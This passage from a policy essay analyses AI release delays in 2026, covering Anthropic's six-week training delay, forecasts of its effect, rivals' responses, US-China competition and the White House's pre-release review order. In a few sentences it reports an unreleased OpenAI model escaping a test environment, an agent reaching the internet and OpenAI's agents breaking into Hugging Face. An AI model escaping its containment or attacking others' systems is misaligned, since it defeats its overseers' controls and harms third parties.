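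The answer also depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals. If they were equally careful, falling behind them would do no harm in this calculation, and any improvement in safety would justify the delay. Mowshowitz has a low opinion of Anthropic's standard, which makes the loss of its lead look less serious.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial." It is nearly half of a three-month lead over another US developer, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers. But waiting six weeks would use up that much of the lead only if Anthropic made no progress in the meantime, and the company is still doing research.

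### Where does the estimate of two to three days come from?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. It used a model of how AI speeds up AI research, which gives a wide range of possible dates. Lifland attributes the small effect to Anthropic's research continuing during the delay, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

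A simple calculation, which isn't the group's own method, gives a similar result. Suppose the next model would make research 6% faster than the current one does. Getting it 42 days late would set research back by only 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days, because researchers would work almost as fast with the current model in the meantime.

The group's estimates for other ways of slowing down are much larger:

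| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
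| Cap of 15% on the share of computing used for capabilities research | The "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Its example developer uses 64% of its computers for capabilities research, so the cap would be a drastic change. The waiting periods work better than Anthropic's six-week training delay because developers would repeat them for each new model, while the delay happens only once. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that developers keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress, which would take far more than a two-week experiment by one company.

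Of these measures, only the cap comes close to the delay Amodei hoped for in September, when he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock, using the same group's model, found that even a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only about four months.

The figure of two to three days also makes it hard for critics to argue both that the delay achieves almost nothing and that it would lose Anthropic the race. If the delay barely changes when Anthropic reaches dangerous capabilities, it probably doesn't shrink the company's research lead much either. Anthropic could still lose sales by launching a product six weeks late.

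The AI Futures Project's estimate measures when a capability first exists. It therefore leaves out the value of holding a finished model back from general release, which changes who can use the capability. By this measure, Anthropic's decision in April to keep Mythos Preview from the public would have no value, because the model already existed. But the decision gave Project Glasswing's partners time to use the model to find and fix flaws. Estimating the value of a hold would require knowing how many important systems defenders protected before attackers had a substitute.

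The next model's arrival date doesn't fully measure the value of the training delay either. Security work that prevented a theft would be worth doing even if that model arrived on the same day.

### What did rivals do after each delay?

OpenAI partly matched Anthropic's April hold by restricting GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders, but it released GPT-5.5 to all customers, with filters, the same month. OpenAI may have moved that launch earlier or later in response to the hold, but there is no public evidence that it did.

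*OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, observed on August 27 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had taken another step with frontier models for nearly two months. According to the article, Anthropic could wait because it had the best models, but it was less clear that OpenAI could, since OpenAI was behind in both revenue and models.

The two-month gap wasn't the result of an agreement to wait. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its training after one of its unreleased models escaped from a test environment. Two months is also close to the normal gap between Anthropic's releases in the first half of the year. Z.ai copied the idea of a defender-first window for GLM-5.3, but made it only two weeks long.

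According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei published his September essay on a Saturday morning, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed in principle to a slowdown. Their companies risked little by agreeing, because nobody had yet defined the slowdown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dissented two days before the essay appeared. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so a slowdown could hurt its sales.

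OpenAI stopped training its most capable models eight days later because an agent had got onto the internet, not because of Amodei's essay. Both of OpenAI's known training pauses in 2026 followed problems with its own models. This suggests that an incident inside a company influences its behavior more than a rival's example does, although two cases are too few to be sure.

When Anthropic announced its training delay in November, OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by the company, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI developers to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence can get, with safeguards in place before each step up. Lotz (2026) also described OpenAI's proposal for shared safety standards in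 *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Neither article reported a matching delay by OpenAI.

A week is too short to judge the response to Anthropic's decision, but shared limits will take much longer to arrange than a pause at one company. Altman has already presented three pacing proposals to OpenAI's staff, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that the company will discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

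### What have developers promised to do if a rival doesn't wait?

Developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, have included provisions for careless rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

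Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models, unless a rival had already created a similar danger. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a weaker promise to delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The November training delay is consistent with that promise. Amodei goes further in one respect in his essay, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

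In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind similarly recommended some protections for the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them. It said its own adoption might depend on what others did.

These clauses are understandable, because waiting may protect nobody once attackers can use a similar model instead. But they also let one careless developer weaken everyone's standards. If one company releases a model with poor safeguards, a second can lower its safeguards to slightly above that level, and a third can then cite both companies to justify lowering its own.

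GLM-5.3 shows how easily a rival could meet the first part of OpenAI's condition, since its weights are public and its safeguards are easy to get past. OpenAI could therefore reasonably argue for relaxing its rules on hacking skills at GLM-5.3's level. Relaxing them for a stronger model would be much harder to justify, because attackers can't get the additional ability from GLM-5.3.

### When waiting alone works

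How much a developer achieves alone depends on whether the danger comes from its own model or from any model with the same abilities.

When the danger comes from a developer's own model, what its rivals do hardly matters. If Anthropic limits internal use of a model that might hack its way out, it protects outsiders from that model whatever OpenAI does. Better security before training also protects Anthropic's weights from thieves, though they could still try another developer. Neither measure needs an agreement, so rivals' refusal to act is a poor excuse for not taking them.

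When any similar model would do the same damage, the developer's lead sets the limit. If it holds back general release for *H* days and attackers get an adequate substitute after *L* days, the hold keeps the capability from them for at most

min(*H*, *L*)

days. In April, *H* was 63 days for most uses. If GPT-5.5 counts as an adequate substitute, *L* was only about two weeks, and Anthropic lost sales for another seven weeks without denying attackers much. If OpenAI's filters kept them from using it for serious attacks, the next candidate was GLM-5.3, which was due 143 days after the Mythos announcement, and all 63 days counted. So the value of Anthropic's hold depended partly on how good its competitor's filters were. Defenders also need access to the model during a hold, and enough time to install fixes before it ends.

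Anthropic's current pause on general release meets some of these conditions. GLM-5.3 already gives attackers roughly the skills of Mythos Preview, so the pause can deny them only what the newer models add. The pause still has a clear purpose, because Anthropic can improve its own filters without waiting for maintainers or hospitals to act. It would be less useful if a rival released an equally strong model with worse filters next month.

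The 14-day wait depends much more on other companies. If Anthropic alone slows its research, the world benefits only until the next developer reaches the same point. If all the leading US developers waited together, *L* would no longer be the gap of a few weeks or months between them. Attackers might then have to wait several months for an open-weight model, and the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

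## Would the United States or China accept a delay while the other advances?

Even if every leading US developer waited, Chinese developers might not. Opponents of a US delay often argue that it would hand the lead in AI to China. That conclusion depends on four claims:

- China is close enough behind to catch up during the delay.
- Delaying a model's release also delays the development of the next one.
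- China wouldn't slow down too.
- A lead in models becomes a lead in power, for example in the ability to hack other countries.

### How close is China?

Most estimates put the best Chinese open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed models. In a joint report with the select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. A six-week delay wouldn't use up even a three-month lead, but a six-month delay might eliminate the lead entirely.

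Anthropic has held back its own models, but it also wants the US to stay well ahead of China. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) estimated that US models were at least several months ahead and argued that the lead could grow to 12 to 24 months by 2028. The paper argued that China has the talent, energy and data to compete, but not enough advanced chips. It cited one analysis that put Huawei's production of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

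US export controls restrict sales of the best chips to China, but Chinese companies have found ways around them. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which is possible because US law covers chip sales but not remote access. Anthropic wants the government to close these gaps and crack down on distillation. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee by the company's head of national security, calls access to chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. It also urges the government not to allow sales of H200-class chips, which are close in performance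 to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Chip controls could make delays easier to accept, because a country with a longer lead can wait longer. Anthropic argues that a close race pushes companies to release models without prudent safety measures and makes governments reluctant to require them. A 12-month lead would be long enough to patch most ordinary systems, but some industrial equipment might still be unpatched after 24 months.

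Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip controls because they would hold back its Chinese competitors. In less than five months, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits despite the controls. A large lead in chips doesn't guarantee an equally large lead in hacking, because a developer with fewer chips can concentrate on that one skill.

### Does a delay in release slow development?

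A developer can keep building its next model while it holds a finished one back from the public. Anthropic produced Mythos 5 while still withholding Mythos Preview. A hold can slow research by reducing the revenue that pays for it, but six weeks of lost sales wouldn't do much damage to a company with $131 billion on hand. Training delays and limits on using AI for research reduce a lead more directly.

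A unilateral delay may set the US back less than it seems to. mtslive's *America First* points out a tension between the popular claims that China will overtake the US if the US slows down and that Chinese developers make progress by copying US models. If Chinese developers depend on US models, slowing US progress would slow China too, and the US could act without a treaty. mtslive calls this speculation and would like to know how much of each foreign model's ability comes from US models.

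The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* roughly estimates the US lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US progress stopped, because Chinese developers would have no new US models to distill or algorithms to copy.

A simple formula, which isn't the group's own, shows what this implies. Suppose that Chinese developers would keep a share *a* of their normal pace if US progress stopped, and that the US slows to a fraction *u* of its normal pace. China then advances at *a* + (1 − *a*)*u*, so a lead of *L* months lasts for

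*L* / (*a*(1 − *u*))

months. If a six-month lead lasts a year when the US stops completely, *a* must be 50%. The table shows how long a six-month lead would last with different values of *a*:

| Pace China could keep without US progress | US stops | US continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of normal | 6 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 24 months |
| 25% | 24 months | 48 months |

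If *a* is 50%, a complete six-week stop would shorten the US lead by only three weeks. But nobody has measured *a*, and it would probably rise during a long pause as Chinese developers put more work into their own research.

Chinese models' hacking ability may also depend less on US models than their other skills do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that distilling a filtered US model teaches little about hacking, and Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities without copying anyone. A US slowdown could therefore hold back Chinese models' general abilities while doing little to limit their hacking ability, which is what makes hardening urgent.

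Holding back general release might even lengthen the US lead, because Chinese developers can't distill a model they can't use. But this would work only if the other US developers also held back similar models, which OpenAI didn't do in April.

The AI Futures Project also argues that racing ahead won't preserve a lead if China can steal the results. US developers can't yet reliably keep out a determined state, so slowing down while improving security could leave the US further ahead later. If China came close to overtaking it, the US could speed up again, but only if it noticed in time, which is hard when developers on both sides keep some of their best models private.

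### Keeping a model from the public but not from the state

A government may want a model withheld from the public while its own agencies use it. An intelligence agency with exclusive access could find flaws in other countries' systems before the owners of those systems could use the same model to look for them. The US came close to this position in April 2026, when the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview and the White House blocked a plan to give about 70 more organizations access.

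The US government has already accepted delays in release, and in June it imposed one on Anthropic. None of these delays required US developers to stop improving their models.

However, delaying a release to benefit an intelligence agency differs from delaying it for hardening. Hardening requires people to report flaws so that others can fix them, while an agency that wants to exploit a flaw has a reason to keep it secret. If the same software runs in a Chinese ministry and an American hospital, keeping a flaw in it secret leaves both exposed. The US has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose, but a model that finds thousands of them would make each decision harder and increase the temptation to keep some secret.

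China is considering rules that also separate use at home from access abroad. On October 16, its commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It would also ban exports of the core technology behind AI agents that serve national defense and core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Because these rules would control exports, Chinese organizations could presumably keep using the technologies at home.

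China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source release, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Z.ai had already published GLM-5.3's weights, so the new rules would probably not restrict that model. If the exemption also covers models published later, a developer could avoid the controls by publishing its model.

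### Would China slow down?

China already requires some checks before release. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt models that companies only develop or use internally. A Chinese regulator can therefore delay a launch without delaying development, and a US hold on releases would have much the same effect.

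Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no single national AI law in early November. On November 3, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the country's planning agency, announced that China would speed up work on one. Zhou's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) reported that the agency also plans safety standards covering an AI system's whole life. Developers would have to pay more attention to risk, and the government would push them to report security incidents and flaws. Companies would get transition periods and "sandboxes," where they could test products under looser rules.

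None of the measures in these accounts is a waiting period for hardening. Wang also promised to keep encouraging open AI development, according to iFeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). The article reported that Chinese open models had 17.1% of global downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American ones. A government proud of this success is unlikely to want to stop developers from publishing weights altogether.

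Chinese officials also present their models as useful for defense. Wang said a Chinese model had recently helped with the response to an international security incident, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). This was probably the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 in its response. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

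Some of the strongest official language about risk came two weeks after Wang's statement, in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing wrote that in an "intelligence explosion," AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might threaten human survival. Qing also described AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems in several cities in 2026, and said that conflicting national rules for disclosing vulnerabilities had delayed efforts to limit the damage from flaws in widely used open-source models.

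But Qing doesn't propose slowing down. The essay calls for keeping AI under human control while leaving industry room to experiment, and it criticizes "certain countries" for repeated export controls that have weakened trust between major powers. It recommends that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and doesn't list cybersecurity among them.

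The essay may not represent a change in policy. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Chinese companies aren't behaving as if a slowdown were coming. Z.ai (Zhipu), for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training."

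Anthropic expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the US has a large lead, because the US would then have more influence. Qing, however, thinks the controls meant to preserve that lead make cooperation harder. Both could be right, since a country that is behind may be more willing to negotiate but less willing to accept a freeze that keeps it behind. Similarly, the US has little reason to accept a delay that lets China catch up. The two governments did agree in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

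### What did Moonshot give up?

In October, the Chinese developer Moonshot deliberately made its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking before publishing the weights. It removed data related to cyberattacks from the model's training, along with the practice tasks that taught those skills, but kept general programming. AsiaOne reported the result on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws:

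| Model | Score on the hacking test |
|---|---|
| Similar version without the safety measures | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

Moonshot's released Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for the unfiltered version and 33% for its predecessor, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The filtering doubled the failure rate but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the predecessor. Somebody with suitable data could also use the published weights to train the missing skills back in.

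The filtering doesn't seem to have made Moonshot's model much worse at other tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming, close to Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Most customers who want a programming assistant won't notice that it is worse at attacking computers.

This is good evidence that one Chinese developer, Moonshot, would give up some of its model's hacking skill without waiting for an agreement. It is much weaker evidence that Moonshot would accept a long delay, since it planned to publish the weights within 12 days of announcing the model. The draft export controls came out only a week before the announcement, too late to have prompted changes to the training data, though Moonshot may have known something similar was coming.

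Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." This standard depends on other developers' models, so if US models become better at hacking, Moonshot can publish a more dangerous model and still meet it. US restraint might therefore encourage some restraint in China, at least at Moonshot, but the company could drop the policy at any time.

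### Does a better model bring more power?

Anthropic says that if a Chinese developer had built something like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. It expects that a state could put such a capability to use in weeks, and quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared Mythos Preview to an opponent that had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun."

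Getting a model first could help a state find new software flaws before others do. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and a state that had discovered it first could have kept it secret for years. The advantage shrinks as defenders patch those flaws and other countries build similar models. Delaying general release gives a rival state this advantage only if the rival already has, or can steal, an equally good model.

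A national lead is less useful for protecting ordinary organizations. The House Homeland Security Committee describes attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was well behind the best US models in AISI's tests that summer. If those reports are right, the attacker didn't need the world's best model, and a better American one would have helped the banks only if someone had used it to find and fix their weaknesses.

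Wider national power depends even less on who has the best model in a given month. Anthropic acknowledges that China could overcome the disadvantage of slightly weaker AI by using it more widely. A six-week gap between models also wouldn't change China's industrial advantages. Chhabra told the Senate that China added more than ten times as much electricity generating capacity as the US in 2024, and that its shipbuilding capacity was more than 200 times as large.

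A small lead is more likely to become decisive if AI soon does most AI research, because the lead could then grow quickly. But in that case, how fast developers improve their models internally would matter more than when they release them.

### American customers, Chinese models

The House investigation, which the two committees began in April, examined American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and found that businesses chose these models because they were cheap, customizable and nearly as good as the best. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed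 25 families of Chinese models.

The committees' chairmen compare this to Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America before the government decided it was dangerous. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it and similar equipment. The chairmen want American developers to offer a competitive open-weight alternative. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) reports that Chinese industry experts called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise costs for American businesses. The newspaper is state-run and has an obvious interest, but the warning about costs is probably right, since low prices were one reason companies chose Chinese models.

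When these customers switch to Chinese models, they affect competition between the two countries as well as between companies. The American developer has less money for research, while the Chinese developer gains influence over the tools and standards that other companies build on. The Chinese developer may not gain any revenue at first, because anyone can download the weights. Airbnb and DoorDash both told House Homeland Security Committee investigators that they had never paid a Chinese developer. The investigators found that state funds and subsidized computing help Chinese developers bear heavy losses, and that some newer licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

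An American company under pressure to release a model can therefore describe its lost sales as a national loss. This argument deserves some weight, but the House report gives little reason to think short holds are driving customers away. Airbnb doesn't need the world's most capable model to summarize a support call, and holding one back wouldn't make a Chinese alternative cheaper. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model in a larger system could take six months, so a company with a similar system built on an American model would be unlikely to replace it because of a six-week wait. During a hold, the American company is more likely to lose customers who are choosing a model for a new product, especially in programming, where Kimi K3.1 Pro is competitive. These customers may keep a Chinese model for years if they choose one.

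The chairmen's solution, American open-weight models, could make cyber hardening more difficult. They warn that people can strip the safeguards from a Chinese open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and the same would be true of an American one. But an American developer could copy Moonshot and leave hacking data out of training. Companies like Airbnb would then have a domestic alternative, and attackers wouldn't get the full abilities of a frontier model.

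## How has the US government dealt with release timing since 2025?

In 2025 the Trump administration worried more about slow AI development than about early releases. It wanted American companies to stay ahead of China, so it dropped the previous administration's reporting rules and tried to stop states from writing their own. Mythos Preview changed this priority within weeks. By the summer of 2026 the government was asking developers to show it their models before release, and had delayed the general release of new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI by a few weeks. Congress still had not passed a law giving any agency power over release dates.

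### What did the government give up in 2025?

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed in October, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies building or planning to build very powerful AI models. Those companies had to disclose planned training and, according to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023), the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

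The order didn't let any agency postpone a release, but an official who knows a dangerous model is coming can at least ask the company to wait.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The government lost a way to make uncooperative developers report, but it kept some early warning because at least one developer continued to share its models voluntarily. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

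Three days after the repeal, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made American leadership in AI the goal of federal policy. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July, recommended cutting regulation and encouraging open-weight models. It also called for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to work with developers to check frontier models for national security risks, but it proposed no waiting period.

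The administration also chose not to enforce a rule from Biden's last days in office that would have put export controls on model weights, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It would have limited where developers could send weights, but not when they could sell access.

In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. A president can't repeal state laws, so the administration set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) lists the task force among the administration's earlier steps.

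### How did 90 days become 30?

The policy began to change about four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported on May 5 that White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for reviewing models. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block them. The same day, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement disappeared from the department's website within days, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*.

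A draft executive order asked developers to give the government access up to 90 days before release. Some of the companies wanted 14 days instead, ITPro reported, citing CNN.

The length of reviews matters partly because they can pile up. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. The average number of models under review at once is the release rate multiplied by the review length. At that rate, about six models would be under review at once if reviews took 90 days, two if they took 30 days, and about one if they took 14 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the resources for a 90-day queue.

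Trump was due to sign the order on May 21. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. People gave several reasons:

- **China.** Trump told reporters that the US was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead."
- **Fear of licensing.** David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called him that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into a compulsory one, slow American developers and give China an edge.
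- **Dislike of regulation.** A source told Axios for *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that Trump "just hates regulation." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had also spoken to him shortly before.
- **Attendance.** Several chief executives couldn't come, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

These reasons are compatible, but only the first comes from Trump on the record. The industry and Trump's supporters were each divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favored voluntary vetting, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had just asked Trump to make testing mandatory.

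The argument about China had some force at 90 days, although the draft let any developer decline. In December, the best Chinese open-weight model lagged by about 90 days on Raschka's general index, so a developer that used the whole period could find itself launching alongside a Chinese equivalent.

Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a review has drawbacks, but they warn that without an agreed process, the White House would improvise one under pressure after the first serious incident and would probably overreach.

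Trump signed the order on June 2, 12 days after the canceled ceremony. The main change was the cut from 90 days to 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The rest of the text was almost identical.

### What does the June order ask for?

The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets out a sequence that a developer can choose to follow:

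1. **A classified benchmark.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, lead work on a secret test of models' cyber abilities and a threshold for concern.
2. **Designation.** The NSA's director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model," after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask for an answer while the model is still under development.
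3. **Government access.** The developer gives the government the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners."
4. **Partner access.** The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure.
5. **Public release.** The order sets no date and no conditions.

The 30 days of access in the third step come before the partners get the model, and the order doesn't specify how long the partners then have it to themselves. Many descriptions, including Washington Technology's, mistakenly place the 30 days before public release.

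Giving the government 30 days of access can delay a release by less than 30 days. A participating developer can agree to a shorter period, and the government can examine the model while the developer runs its own final tests. Suppose a developer finishes a model on March 1 and needs three weeks for those tests, so it would be ready to release on March 22. If the government gets access on March 1 and uses all 30 days, it finishes on March 31, which delays the release by nine days. If it gets a nearly finished version ten days earlier, it causes no delay.

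The process can also take longer than 30 days. If trusted partners get six weeks of access after the government's 30 days, the public waits until May 12. Those six weeks are more useful for hardening, because the companies that own the software can use the model to look for flaws. The government's 30 days would help those companies only if the government shared what it found, and many of them take longer than 30 days just to install a patch.

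The order also asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate." Project Glasswing's first group had included few organizations like these.

The threshold is secret, so outsiders can't check which models should qualify. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that the government could widen or narrow the reviews without public notice.

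Under the order, "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory license or approval before release. Officials therefore can't use that section to create a license requirement, but they can still use their powers under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later. Axios summarized the provision as a bar on licensing, which is broader than the wording.

### What is in the framework?

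The order gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but wouldn't describe the framework.

*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials briefed a group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on August 4. Companies had commented on an earlier draft of the framework, but the White House didn't let them scan or photograph the final copy. Axios reported that some companies were more or less relying on memory.

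The public's information therefore comes from people who attended, mostly through Axios. The framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part. These officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the test results more relevant but leaves less time to run the review alongside development.

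The review excludes open-weight models, which makes little sense for hardening because nobody can recall them if they turn out to be dangerous. An American developer could avoid the review by choosing this riskier kind of release. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

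Adding them wouldn't bring in Chinese developers. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the talks, who said that the system relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that."

People who disagree about regulation criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that the public couldn't see a rulebook meant to protect it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime," according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies that weren't briefed may also stay out because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

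There may be a good reason to hide the benchmark itself, since developers could train a model to score just below a known threshold. There seems to be much less reason to hide the length of a review, the choice of trusted partners or a developer's right to appeal. Defenders need to know when they will get a model and how to apply for it.

The final copy also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier, using a model that the public couldn't buy.

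### What does Gold Eagle do?

The order also created a clearinghouse for flaws that AI models find. The administration launched it in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, and open-source software providers take part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

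The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate scans of the same software, check which flaws are real, rank them, and coordinate patches. It had already started receiving and ranking flaws by the time of its launch, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). Anthropic has promised to take part.

This could help defenders more than a longer release delay. Many of Anthropic's own reports to maintainers were duplicates, and duplication can only grow when several developers scan the same libraries. With a shared ranking, a volunteer would also know which of 50 reports to read first. But Gold Eagle can't write a volunteer's patches or shut down a power plant to install them, so it helps most with triage.

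GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reported that the clearinghouse's success depends on whether companies are willing to share what they find. Companies may be reluctant to trust it because the order gives the NSA a role in it, and the NSA may want to keep some flaws secret. A database of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target for thieves.

In another objection reported by Cybersecurity Dive, Alex Stamos pointed out that Congress had assigned this kind of work to CISA before Trump cut back the agency. The Treasury knows banks well but has less experience with water systems or hospitals.

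### Did any release date move?

At least two did, both before officials had finished the framework.

| Model | What the government did | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed export controls on June 12 | Fable 5 went offline until July 1; some US organizations got Mythos 5 back from June 26 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to start with approved partners | Limited preview from June 26, public launch on July 9 |
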